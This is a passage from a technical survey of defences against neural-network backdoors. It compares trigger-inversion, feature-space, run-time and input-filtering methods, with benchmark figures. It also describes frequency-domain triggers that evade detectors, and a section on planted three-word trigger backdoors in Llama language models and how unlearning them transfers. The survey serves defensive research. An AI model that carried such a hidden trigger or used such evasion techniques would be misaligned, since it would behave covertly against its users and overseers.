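The part vb is a fixed pattern, like SIG's stripes, while c(x)b depends on every pixel in the image. This second part usually matters more at low frequencies. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies and that the coefficients shrink quickly as the frequency rises. So c(x) can be large and varies between images at low frequencies, but it is usually small at high frequencies, where a strong enough trigger looks much like a fixed pattern. FIBA, an attack described in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), mixes the low-frequency components of two images,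 so it belongs to the harder, low-frequency kind.

A UNet combines information from the whole image, so P and Q can probably approximate such triggers. One coefficient out of 1,024 is also far below the mask limit. UNICORN's experiments do not establish whether the optimiser would find these triggers from ten images per class.

The definition requires φ to be invertible, but it still allows for BppAttack's rounding, which destroys information. Only the change of representation has to be reversible, not the overwriting step. Truncation in binary form is an example, but it overwrites three of every eight bits, so its mask covers 37.5% of the space, well over UNICORN's 10% limit.

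The learned networks have another way to represent rounding. The first constraint applies to Q only when it receives an unaltered output of P, so it doesn't limit what Q does once the mask and pattern have changed part of that output. In principle, Q can return the original picture when the output is unaltered and a rounded, warped or filtered one when it is altered. The trigger is then mostly in Q's weights, and even a small mask can produce a large change. UNICORN can therefore represent a very wide range of functions, but invertibility and mask size restrict the search less than the definition suggests. Most of the restriction has to come from the SSIM and disentanglement constraints.

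Those two constraints exclude some real triggers. The SSIM limit is based on the assumption that the attacker wants triggered images to look like the originals, so a large patch or a heavy filter may violate it. Like Neural Cleanse, UNICORN is poorly suited to backdoors that affect images of only one class.

### Starting from captured triggered inputs

Sometimes a defender has not only the model but also a few images that an operator saved after noticing they were strangely misclassified. BEAGLE, Cheng and colleagues' method, starts from about ten such images, 100 clean ones and a pre-trained image generator. It separates each saved image into a clean picture and a trigger, then uses the triggers to build scanners for other models.

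The program separates the trigger from a captured image in a loop. It subtracts its current guess at the trigger from the image and passes the result through the generator, which removes whatever doesn't look like a natural picture. It then subtracts this cleaner picture from the captured image to get a better guess at the trigger. Three checks guide the process. The cleaned picture must receive its correct label, the trigger must send the 100 clean images to the target label, and putting the trigger back on the cleaned picture must reproduce the captured image.

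BEAGLE can describe a trigger in two forms. One is the patch formula of Neural Cleanse. The other computes each new pixel from the 3-by-3 block around the old one, separately for each colour channel:

x'(i, j) = Σ w(i, j, p, q) x(i + p, j + q) + bias(i, j)

where p and q run from −1 to 1. Every pixel has its own nine weights and bias. If a pixel has a value of 100 and its right-hand neighbour 120, weights of 0.5 on each give 110, which shifts the picture by half a pixel at that point. A 32-by-32 colour image needs 30,720 of these numbers, compared with at most 72 for DeBackdoor's warp template. A smoothing penalty keeps the weights of nearby pixels similar.

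This map can express changes of brightness and contrast, blurring, fixed added patterns, and warps that move pixels by less than one position. It can't express longer warps, because the source pixel lies outside the block. It also can't express rounding, which isn't a linear function of pixel values, or overwriting a frequency coefficient, which requires the whole image. The black-and-white Gotham filter mixes colour channels, which the map can't do either. Yet the Gotham trigger that BEAGLE recovered had an ASR of 100%, so an approximation was evidently enough to activate the backdoor.

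When the program has captured images to match, it can usually identify which form the transform takes. It tries two versions of each form and keeps the one with the highest attack success rate (ASR). For a warp, the correct version reached an ASR of 97%, and the best of the others reached 84%.

To build a scanner, Cheng and colleagues group similar triggers and record the mean and spread of their properties. The patches from one set of TrojAI models averaged 1,317 pixels in size, with a standard deviation of 284, so the scanner penalises any candidate outside about 1,033 to 1,600 pixels. Other scanners can use the same penalties. On CIFAR-10, adding them raised the accuracy of ABS from 58% to 93% on warps and from 50% to 90% on sine-wave stripes, with five backdoored models of each type for analysis.

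Flexible functions can also find effective triggers in clean models. In the warp test, the triggers that ABS recovered from clean models had an average ASR of 20% with its original settings. With BEAGLE's map, the average rose to 80%, compared with 94% for backdoored models. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the map's expressiveness, which lets the search produce adversarial perturbations. A threshold of 88% still separated the two groups fairly well, but the margin was much narrower than the 94% alone suggests.

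Without captured images, the program cannot check that the trigger reproduces what the attacker did, so it would accept any change that sends clean images to the target label. UNICORN faces this problem. The defender can still use scanners built from other people's captures, but only for kinds of trigger that someone has already caught. When Cheng and colleagues tested 20 models with a warp backdoor, their patch scanner found none of them and their filter scanner found two.

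### Searching through an image generator

Another way to exclude meaningless changes is to restrict the search to patterns that resemble pictures. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, use a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture through a series of small denoising steps. Theirs had already trained on about 64 million images. The suspect classifier steers each step by shifting the mean of the next image:

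μ' = μ + Σ ∇ log [f(target | x) / f(source | x)] + λη

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance that the diffusion model would use on its own. The gradient term pushes the picture towards the target label and away from a chosen source label, and η is random noise that should disrupt fragile adversarial patterns. After 50 steps, the program accepts the picture as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives the target label a high enough probability, such as 95%. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

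The program then adds the candidate to images of the source class, subtracts the source label's probability from the target label's for each image, and averages the differences. The model's score is the highest average over all pairs of labels. The search needs no data but the scoring needs images, so Mirzaei and colleagues' description of the method as data-free applies only to the search. The earlier search in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) also needed no clean data. It started from noise images and looked for changes that strongly activate the network's neurons.

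The diffusion model accounts for much of the performance. In six rounds of TrojAI, replacing it with a direct search over pixels lowered accuracy by 10 to 27 points, while leaving out the added noise lowered it by 1 to 4. The method needs a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, or 1,806 searches for 43 traffic signs. A faster version uses only the most dissimilar source class for each target, which reduces this to 43. Mirzaei and colleagues say this keeps the same detection power, but their results show a loss of 2 to 6 points.

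DISTIL's triggers are much simpler than UNICORN's or BEAGLE's. Each is a single picture that DISTIL adds to every image, so it can't move pixels, round them or adapt a filter to the photograph underneath. By the formula above, it can imitate an attack that overwrites a high-frequency coefficient but not one that overwrites a low-frequency coefficient, and a generator trained on photographs may rarely produce the regular patterns this requires. Even so, on CIFAR-10 DISTIL classified 84.4% of models correctly when the attack was a warp and 88.7% when it was rounding. Mirzaei and colleagues expect backdoored models to be unusually sensitive to shortcut patterns, so that a pattern other than the planted trigger can still expose the backdoor.

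UNICORN did worse in their comparison than in its own paper. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 65.3% for warps, 75.4% for rounding and 82.9% for patches. The models tested included 100 clean ones and some newer architectures, such as vision transformers. Researchers who rerun a rival method may also miss its best settings. But a defender with an unfamiliar network has little reason to expect the 92.5% that UNICORN originally reached on warps.

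A narrow search can still do better on patch-like triggers, which make up most of those in the TrojAI rounds. K-Arm, which searches only for patches, beat DISTIL in three of the six rounds, scoring 91.3% against 83.1% in the first. In the last round, DISTIL scored 80.4% against K-Arm's 61.7%.

DISTIL scored 91.0% on LF, an attack in the comparison named after low frequencies. This score is weak evidence of how DISTIL would perform against triggers that overwrite coefficients. LF comes from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, and *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes that paper's method as producing smooth but visible triggers in the image itself.

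### When a learned generator fails

A fourth approach trains a network to turn clean images into triggered ones, without an inverse network. BTI-DBF, published in 2024, does this after separating the activations that a model needs for ordinary classification from those that a backdoor might use. Such a generator can express almost any change to an image, so its failures probably come from the search rather than from limits on the transforms it can represent.

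*BAN* (2024) found that the separation can fail because BTI-DBF puts no limit on the mask that selects the ordinary activations. The mask tends to grow until it covers all of them, leaving none to attribute to a backdoor. Limiting the mask fixed this in *BAN*'s tests. As with UNICORN, the optimiser needed a constraint as well as a flexible network.

Some failures are harder to repair. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but that its result for a blended trigger was very different from the planted pattern. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested BTI-DBF on a dense pattern covering the whole image, using 5% of the clean data. The generated images were spread about evenly over the classes, with no sign of a target label. A network can learn to add a checkerboard to an image, so the function class is probably not the problem. *Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF couldn't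 separate the pattern from the image content because the two overlap everywhere.

*InverTune* (2025), which repairs image-text models such as CLIP, still uses a mask and pattern rather than a more flexible function, and its search usually converges within a few hundred iterations. The paper says that a mask and pattern can reconstruct even global transformations. They can reproduce a fade or a uniform tint, but no fixed mask and pattern can warp every image.

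### Why a working trigger may not be the planted one

Even a successful search can't identify the attacker's transform. Suppose UNICORN has found P, Q, m and t. If P doubled all its outputs, Q halved its inputs and t were twice as large, the triggered images would be the same. Shuffling the outputs of P also leaves the images unchanged, as long as m and t are shuffled in the same way and Q restores the order. No experiment on the model can distinguish these versions, because the model receives identical images from all of them. UNICORN can therefore find a change that activates a backdoor, but it can't establish whether the attacker worked with frequencies, colours or binary digits.

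The change that the search finds may also differ from the planted one. *Lilith* (2026) cites studies in which a known trigger still worked after its size or opacity had changed, and notes that the limits of this tolerance are poorly understood. Wang and colleagues accept that UNICORN's triggers may not match the injected ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations that the two produce in an EfficientNet-B0, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.88 for patches but only 0.69 for rounding, although the recovered rounding trigger worked on 95.89% of images.

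An accidental trigger may work as well as the planted one for detection, but the difference matters more when the defender wants to know the attacker's target. In Mirzaei and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, DISTIL classified 86.9% of models correctly when the attack used rounding, but identified the right target label for only 65% of the backdoored ones. UNICORN identified it for 40%.

Repair depends on the recovered trigger too, because defenders usually retrain the model on triggered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, retraining with UNICORN's triggers lowered the ASR of the rounding attack only from 99.8% to 81.0%. DISTIL's triggers lowered it to 9.0%, even though they are pictures added to the image and can't reproduce rounding. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the defender found the planted trigger either. Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion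 can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target label. Even if the search recovers one of them exactly, the others may remain in the model.

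## Looking for the backdoor's effect inside the network

A defender may not need a template or a learned transform to describe how the attacker changed the image. Any trigger works only if it pushes the network towards the target label. The same layers produce that label whether the attacker added a patch, warped the image or changed a frequency coefficient, and a defender who has the model's weights can search those layers directly.

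Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the strongest case for looking inside the network. An attacker can insert a trigger into a digital image in uncountably many ways, so even a very large collection of template searches would miss most of them. They also expect triggers to be simpler inside the network than in the image. A warp changes each photograph differently, but the network has to learn to recognise it, so at some layer those changes may become nearly the same shift in the activations.

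However, a clean classifier also has internal states that lead to each label. For example, the activations for a real cat push the output towards "cat". A defender who doesn't try to recover the transform therefore needs another way to distinguish a backdoor's effect from that of ordinary image content, and each method makes a different assumption about how the two differ.

### Inverting the trigger in feature space

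The group behind UNICORN tried this approach first. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, applied Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern to the network's activations instead of the pixels. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model at the last convolutional layer into A, which turns an image into activations, and B, which turns the activations into a label. For each candidate label y, it minimises

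ℓ(y, B((1 − m)A(x) + mt))

where the mask m may cover at most 5% of the activations. A ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has 8,192 activations at this point, so the mask can overwrite about 410 of them.

FeatureRE assumes that the activations carrying the backdoor take roughly the same values on every triggered image, while the rest vary freely with the picture. Wang and colleagues describe the triggered images as lying on a hyperplane in feature space. To check this, they trained six backdoored models, picked the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor, and found that the combined size of these neurons' activations was similar on most triggered images. This finding is weaker than the assumption, because two sets of activations can have the same overall size but very different values. UNICORN's disentanglement constraint later used the same idea as FeatureRE.

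Pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, but activations have no such limits. An unrestricted search might therefore find activations that force any label on a clean model. To keep the search realistic, FeatureRE also trains a UNet that alters the clean images, and sets t to the average activations of the altered images. The altered images must stay close to the originals, and their masked activations must vary little from one image to the next. FeatureRE therefore still learns a transform, though without an inverse, and a trigger that changes the image heavily may violate the limit on how far altered images can differ from the originals.

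FeatureRE flags a model if overwriting the activations makes it assign more than 80% of clean images to the candidate label. The test used ten clean images per class and, for each attack, 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. FeatureRE classified 98% of models correctly for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for warps and 95% for the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image. K-Arm, which searches for patches, classified 100%, 50%, 73% and 55% correctly on the same attacks.

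FeatureRE repairs a model by reversing the sign of the activations under the mask. This lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) across warps, filters and the input-aware attack from 96.8% to 0.3% and hardly affected clean accuracy.

### Looking for a shared shift

Li and colleagues gave up the learned transform as well. Their method, CEPA, looks for a separate change δₓ to each clean image x and a single shift μ in the activations f at some internal layer. For a target label t, it minimises the average over the clean images of

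−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

where pₜ is the model's probability for the target label. The first term rewards changes that produce this label, and the second penalises changes that move the activations by anything other than the shared shift. The program alternates between improving the δₓ and resetting μ to their average effect. The changes start at zero, which tends to keep them small.

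Any triggered image equals the original plus some difference, so the per-image differences δₓ can represent every trigger, including warps, rounding and overwritten frequency coefficients. They can also represent an adversarial perturbation for each image, which would fool a clean model. To tell the two apart, CEPA assumes that a backdoor moves the activations of different images in the same direction and by an unusually large amount, while adversarial perturbations do not.

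Suppose a layer has two activations and three images shift them by (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0). The mean shift has size 10 and the spread around it is 0.8, so the ratio of spread to size is 0.08. For shifts of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−4, −4), the mean has size 2.8 and the spread is 8.3, so the ratio is 2.9. CEPA computes the size of the mean shift and this ratio for every label and looks for an outlier, as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes.

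The method needs no training data, but it needs some clean images (90 in the CIFAR-10 tests). The table lists the anomaly index of the attacker's target label in one ResNet18 per attack, and the corresponding values for a clean model. An index above 2 traditionally counts as an outlier. The chessboard is a faint pattern covering the whole image.

| Model | Layer 5, size | Layer 5, ratio | Layer 13, size | Layer 13, ratio |
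|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.47 | 2.54 | 9.13 | 3.58 |
| WaNet warp | 7.11 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 2.72 |
| Chessboard | 7.48 | 5.72 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Blend | 7.25 | 2.25 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.02 |

The indices at layer 5 separate all four backdoored models from the clean one, but those at layer 13 miss the chessboard backdoor. In a second network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a patch backdoor's index by size was 28.44 at layer 5 and 0.52 at layer 10. FeatureRE, by contrast, worked best at the last convolutional layer. So a defender may have to guess the layer even when they don't have to guess the transform. This is easier, because a network has a limited number of layers and the defender can try them all. But testing more layers, like testing more templates, produces more false alarms. Li and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any index at any layer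 reaches 2, and this rule would flag the clean model in the table.

The results also cover only one model per attack, which is too few to estimate error rates well. The search took about two hours for the CIFAR-10 model, which took only 20 minutes to train, and 40 hours for the CIFAR-100 model. If the trigger might affect only one source class, CEPA has to search pairs of labels, which requires 90 searches on CIFAR-10 instead of ten.

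CEPA can apply the recovered shift, μ, to new images by finding a change to each image that moves its activations by μ. These changes produced the target label on 81% of images for the warp attack and on 89% to 93% for the other attacks. Some of this success may come from the fitting, since an optimiser that can alter every pixel can often fool a clean model too. But for the patch backdoor, the average change was in the same place as the real patch, even though the formula has no term for patches.

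### Measuring margins without recovering a trigger

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) detects backdoors without trying to recover the trigger. For each label, the detector starts from several random inputs and alters them to make the model's raw output for that label exceed the others by as much as possible. It records the largest margin it finds and checks whether one label's margin is an outlier. The inputs needn't resemble photographs or contain anything like the real trigger, so the method requires no clean images.

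MM-BD looks for a label with an unusually high margin, which is an effect of training on the trigger. The trigger has to override everything in an image that indicates its true class, such as a dog, and it has to do so in nearly every image. Li and colleagues explain that the network therefore overfits to the trigger and responds to it with very large internal signals. These signals let the target label reach an unusually high margin, whichever transform the attacker used and however many source classes the trigger affects.

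MM-BD relies on one label standing out, and on an attack being the cause. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to backdoors with a sufficiently high ASR. Like Neural Cleanse, MM-BD compares labels with one another, so all-to-all attacks could be harder for it to detect. A clean model might also cause a false alarm if one class is much easier to recognise than the others. When MM-BD raises an alarm, the defender learns which label is suspicious but gets no trigger to try on fresh images, and so cannot directly check whether the alarm is right.

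The same paper uses the overfitting to repair models without changing their weights. It sets an upper limit on each neuron's activation, as low as possible without reducing accuracy on a few clean images. The limits cut down the large activations that a trigger causes and rarely affect ordinary images.

FreeEagle, which also examines internal activations, did better than DeBackdoor's templates on single-class filter backdoors but worse on the backdoor triggered by rams in green meadows. That trigger doesn't transform the image, so one might have expected an internal detector to handle it well.

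### When the backdoor is not prominent

*BAN* found that methods that ignore the input transform often handled a simple patch worse than a warp, although they should handle it at least as well. The paper compared several detectors on 20 backdoored models for each attack and 20 clean models, using three network architectures. The table gives the percentage of models that each detector classified correctly. The results for BTI-DBF include the limit that the paper added to its mask.

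| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 100 | 90 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet18, patch | 100 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| ResNet18, blend | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| ResNet18, WaNet warp | 55 | 75 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ResNet18, input-aware | 0 | 75 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet18, BppAttack rounding | 0 | 60 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
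| Mean over all three architectures | 60.6 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 86.4 | 97.2 |

FeatureRE caught 14 of the 20 patch backdoors in ResNet18 models, while Neural Cleanse, the oldest method in the table, caught all 20. The pattern was similar on VGG16, but on DenseNet121 FeatureRE caught 19 patch backdoors and Neural Cleanse caught 18.

The bottom row can mislead because clean models make up only a sixth of its weight. A detector that flagged every model would score 83.3%, more than FeatureRE or UNICORN. UNICORN flagged 20 of the 60 clean models, compared with one in 20 in its own paper. BAN flagged none, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

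According to *BAN*, feature-space methods missed the patches because they look for activations that differ strongly from those for ordinary content, and a patch backdoor may not produce any. To show this, *BAN* divided the last activations into a part that suffices for normal classification and a remainder. In a model with a warping backdoor, classifying clean images from the remainder alone gave a loss of 2.34, about the same as guessing evenly among ten classes (2.30). In a model with a patch backdoor, the loss was only 0.26, so the remainder still contained plenty of ordinary information and the division hadn't isolated the backdoor.

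The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because a nearly empty remainder would classify badly even without a backdoor. The remainder made up 72% of the mask's total weight for the patch but only 10% for the warp. The missed detections do point to a problem, but this explanation for it is less certain.

BAN addresses this by multiplying each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to increase the loss on clean images as much as possible. The resulting mistakes are spread over the classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the easiest way to cause mistakes is often to activate the backdoor, so many images receive the target label. This effect varied from run to run, so BAN also splits the activations as described above and passes only the remainder to the final layer. It flags the model if the predictions then concentrate on one label.

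Instead of a known transform, BAN assumes that the backdoor is a weak point in the weights, which noise can activate without any trigger in the input. BAN is fast because it doesn't have to search each label separately. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it took 56 seconds, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. On a DenseNet121, it took 134 seconds, while FeatureRE took about 1.7 hours. With 200 ImageNet classes, BAN took 19 minutes and BTI-DBF took 97. But BAN used clean images amounting to 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, five times as many as FeatureRE used in its own tests.

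The noise also helps with repair. BAN retrains the model to give correct labels both with and without it, which lowered the mean ASR over five attacks from 99.3% to 2.2%. FeatureRE's repair worked almost perfectly against the warp and input-aware attacks, as in its own paper, but left ASR at 99.8% for the patch and 98.1% for the rounding trigger. Even plain retraining on clean images reduced ASR to below 5% for the warp, input-aware and rounding attacks, but left it at 87.8% for the patch and 100% for the blend. BAN's repair lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, but by about seven points on the 200-class ImageNet models with a warp backdoor.

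### Correcting activations at run time

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still correct its activations as each image passes through. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a trigger shifts the activations in a consistent direction at some layer. Subtracting that shift from a triggered image's activations should roughly recover those of the clean image, and the remaining layers can then produce the correct label.

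They first tested the assumption by measuring the average shift directly from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. For over half of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, subtracting this shift at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The best layer depended mainly on the attack. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, correcting the output of the first convolutional layer raised accuracy on FTrojan, a frequency-domain attack, from 0% to 93.5%. For warped images, correcting at that layer gave only 13.3%, but correcting two blocks later gave 89.7%. For the input-aware attack, the correction had to come after the last block.

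The first convolutional layer is linear, so adding a fixed pattern v to any image shifts the layer's output by the same amount, Wv, where W is the layer's weights. A warp adds no fixed pattern, so its shifts can have a common direction only after later layers have processed the image.

An operator normally has no such pairs. FIRE instead starts with about 100 clean images and a stream of inputs that some other detector has already flagged. It estimates the direction as

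b = ½(mean flagged − mean clean) + ½(mean flagged − mean flagged after blurring and colour changes)

where each mean refers to the activations at one layer. The second half relies on the idea that blurring and colour changes damage triggers more than they damage ordinary content. FIRE updates b with every flagged image, tries the layers from first to last, and returns the first corrected prediction that differs from the original one.

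The results were well below those with known pairs. On the same ResNet18, accuracy across the attacks ranged from 4% to 29% on the first flagged image and from 64% to 86% on the tenth. By the tenth image, FIRE did better than ZIP, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, in all 21 combinations. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds. However, ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the edges, did better than FIRE on the frequency trigger in two of the three dataset and network combinations and took at most 5.3 milliseconds.

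FIRE doesn't need to know the transform because it starts from images that someone else has already flagged as triggered. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, mean accuracy on the tenth image fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%. But this average doesn't show the effect on the clean images. FIRE favours an answer that differs from the model's original one, so if the model had classified a clean image correctly, changing the answer makes it wrong.

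### Removing one backdoor to suppress others

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger or an example of its effect. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) used eight backdoors in language models, each with its own three-word trigger. One trigger, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", made the model continue in French. The other triggers made it switch to German, write in capitals or lower case, express a positive or negative sentiment, or state that its name was Bob or Alice.

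The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They trained the model for 20 steps on texts of which 1% contained the chosen trigger followed by a normal continuation, which taught the model to ignore that trigger. At 1,024 texts per step, this came to about 205 examples with the trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that change letter case also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers didn't suppress the backdoors, so the model hadn't just forgotten them during further training.

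The transfer was uneven. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly intact, and removing backdoors of other types barely affected "Bob" or "Alice". To explain this, Bouger and colleagues built a profile of each removal by measuring how much it changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block. They defined the distance between two removals as the sum of the absolute differences between their profiles. If one removal changes three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0 and another changes them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the distance is 0.2. Removing one backdoor tended to eliminate another when the profiles of their removals were similar. For the Llama model, the mean rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was 0.93.

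Part of this correlation may be automatic, since any method that suppresses a backdoor is likely to change the activations on its trigger in similar ways. A defender also can't use the distance to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating the distance requires that backdoor's trigger.

Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. They have not tested the whole procedure against an unknown attack. The closest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during the original training. Bouger and colleagues later added six more. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing one of these six, the lower-case backdoor, also weakened the French and German ones.

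The method assumes that the defender's backdoor and the attacker's depend on similar internal changes. The experiments varied the behaviour widely, but the trigger was always three uncommon words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore triggers of this form, in which case a trigger with a different length, form or position might still work.

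## Inspecting or filtering inputs when the frequency range is unknown

A trigger only works if the attacker sends it to the model in an input, so the operator of a running system can act on each image as it arrives. This makes the unknown frequency range much less of a problem, because the operator only has to disrupt the trigger. A defender who searches the model for a frequency trigger has to find the coefficients, the values written into them and the target label. Shrinking, compressing or blurring an image changes many frequencies at once, so one operation can disable triggers even in bands the operator has not identified. Many of these defences also work without access to the model's weights.

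Some defences inspect the image and reject it if it looks manipulated. Others alter the image to disable a possible trigger, then classify the result. Both depend on triggers differing from ordinary image content, and early research found such a difference in the high frequencies.

### High-frequency traces of pixel triggers

In natural photographs, the average strength of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the strength to about a quarter. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* compared the cosine spectra of clean images with those of images carrying eight kinds of trigger, including white squares, blended pictures, faint optimised noise and facial features added by an image generator. All eight left unusually strong high frequencies.

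These traces have several causes. A white square has sharp edges, which take many high-frequency waves to represent in a cosine transform. A blended picture may be smooth by itself, but overlaying it on an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels vary more. Image generators leave high-frequency artefacts when they enlarge a small internal representation into a full-size picture.

The paper used the traces to train a detector that needs neither the suspect model nor a real trigger. To create training examples, the paper altered clean images with a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint blend of another photograph. The detector learned to distinguish the cosine transforms of clean images from those of altered ones. For 32-by-32 images, it had six convolutional layers. For face photographs 224 pixels wide, a single linear layer was enough, because larger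 images have more high-frequency coefficients in which a trace can appear.

The detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images across three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of images with white-square triggers, 96.3% of those with blended triggers and over 99% of those with each of the other five trigger types. A detector trained on pixels instead of frequencies caught only 1.4% of images with white-square triggers.

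The reported accuracies imply that the frequency detector also flagged about 2.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, the 2.3% rate means rejecting about 23 clean images for every triggered one. The test triggers were new to the detector, but most resembled the damage it had trained on. The results are therefore good evidence that it recognises new patches and blends, but weaker evidence that it recognises other kinds of trigger.

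The detector's accuracy also depended on the kind of picture. After training on CIFAR-10, it caught at least 96% of every type of trigger on traffic signs, but also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and their damaged copies cut the false alarms to about 17%, but reduced the share of blends caught from 96.2% to 45.7%.

The same paper then designed smooth triggers without high-frequency traces. On traffic signs, the detector caught only 55.3% of these, with a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Adding the smooth trigger to the training data raised detection to 85.5%, with about 13% false alarms.

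On CIFAR-10, a detector retrained on one simple blurred pattern recognised that pattern but missed other blurred triggers. Retraining on the optimised smooth trigger instead allowed it to detect 89.4% of blurred triggers outside its training data. The detector could therefore cover lower frequencies, but only after someone had built a suitable training example.

### Attacks that choose their frequencies

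Later attackers chose frequencies deliberately. Wang, Yao and colleagues' *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* presents FTrojan, which places a faint signal in selected middle and high frequencies of an image's colour information. On five datasets it reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.56 points.

Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models anomaly indices of 1.62 on traffic signs and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, both below its detection threshold of 2. ABS recovered no working trigger on CIFAR-10. STRIP rejected 2% of the triggered traffic signs and 4.1% of the clean ones.

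These defences were not designed to inspect frequencies, and FTrojan still adds energy at frequencies the cosine-transform detector checks. However, Wang and colleagues report that FTrojan also bypassed or seriously weakened defences based on anomaly detection and smoothing in the frequency domain.

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* fits the trigger to the model by measuring how much each frequency affects a clean model's errors, then placing the trigger in the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, these were about a tenth of all frequencies. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.4% and clean accuracy did not fall.

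Neural Cleanse and STRIP both missed this backdoor. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in the activations of training images, flagged 6% to 45% of the poisoned images in three networks, and 6% to 7% of the clean ones. Comparing the model's frequency sensitivity with that of a clean model didn't help much either. Patches, blends and triggers in the least sensitive frequencies clearly changed the sensitivity pattern, but the attack on the most sensitive frequencies changed it only slightly.

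Other attacks, including the smooth triggers and FIBA, use low frequencies instead. A detector can't treat strong low frequencies as suspicious, because almost every photograph has them.

*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* presents DUBA, an attack meant to be faint in both the pixels and the frequency spectrum. To the extent that it succeeds, it leaves neither the high-frequency trace that the cosine-transform detector relies on nor a visible pattern.

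### Altering every input

An operator who can't tell which images carry a trigger can alter all of them. *Check Your Other Door!* proposes doing this with JPEG compression, which discards mostly fine detail, or with an autoencoder, which compresses each image and reconstructs it. On CIFAR-10, compressing images by 20% lowered the attack success rate of the paper's own attack to almost zero, and an autoencoder disabled the attack almost completely. But FIBA's trigger mostly survived both methods, since neither removes much low-frequency content.

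An attacker can also prepare for the filter by training the model on compressed images. The ASR then stayed above 80% even beyond 25% compression, by which point clean accuracy had dropped by ten points. This preparation weakens the attack when the attacker can poison only a few images. With 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, preparing for both compression and the autoencoder cut the ASR from 72% to 3%, even when the defender used no filter. With 1% poisoned, the ASR was still 90%.

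A stronger filter removes more triggers but also more of the picture. *REFINE* shows this on CIFAR-10 with ShrinkPad and with BDMAE, which masks parts of the image and fills them in with a trained network. Increasing ShrinkPad's padding or the share of the image that BDMAE masked lowered both the ASR and clean accuracy. The operator doesn't know which features belong to the trigger, so a filter has to change features that the model needs as well.

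Moderate settings can reduce clean accuracy and still fail to stop an attack. In *REFINE*'s comparison, ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by an average of 6.2 points over seven attacks. It still left the attack success rate at 35% for a warp and 100% for BATT, an attack whose trigger is a rotation of the whole image.

### How Lite-BD filters one band at a time

*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) uses the model's predicted labels to decide how much filtering an image needs, and assumes the operator cannot see the weights. Miah and Bi tested ten ways of distorting and restoring an image against five attacks. Shrinking the image to half its size and enlarging it again reduced the attack success rate (ASR) most on average, so they made this the first stage of their method.

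The program first records the model's label for the incoming image. It then shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which has learned from other photographs how to add plausible detail. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 98 and 102. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 100 everywhere, which leaves no trace of the pattern for the network to restore. A slower change, such as 100, 100, 104, 104, survives as 100, 104.

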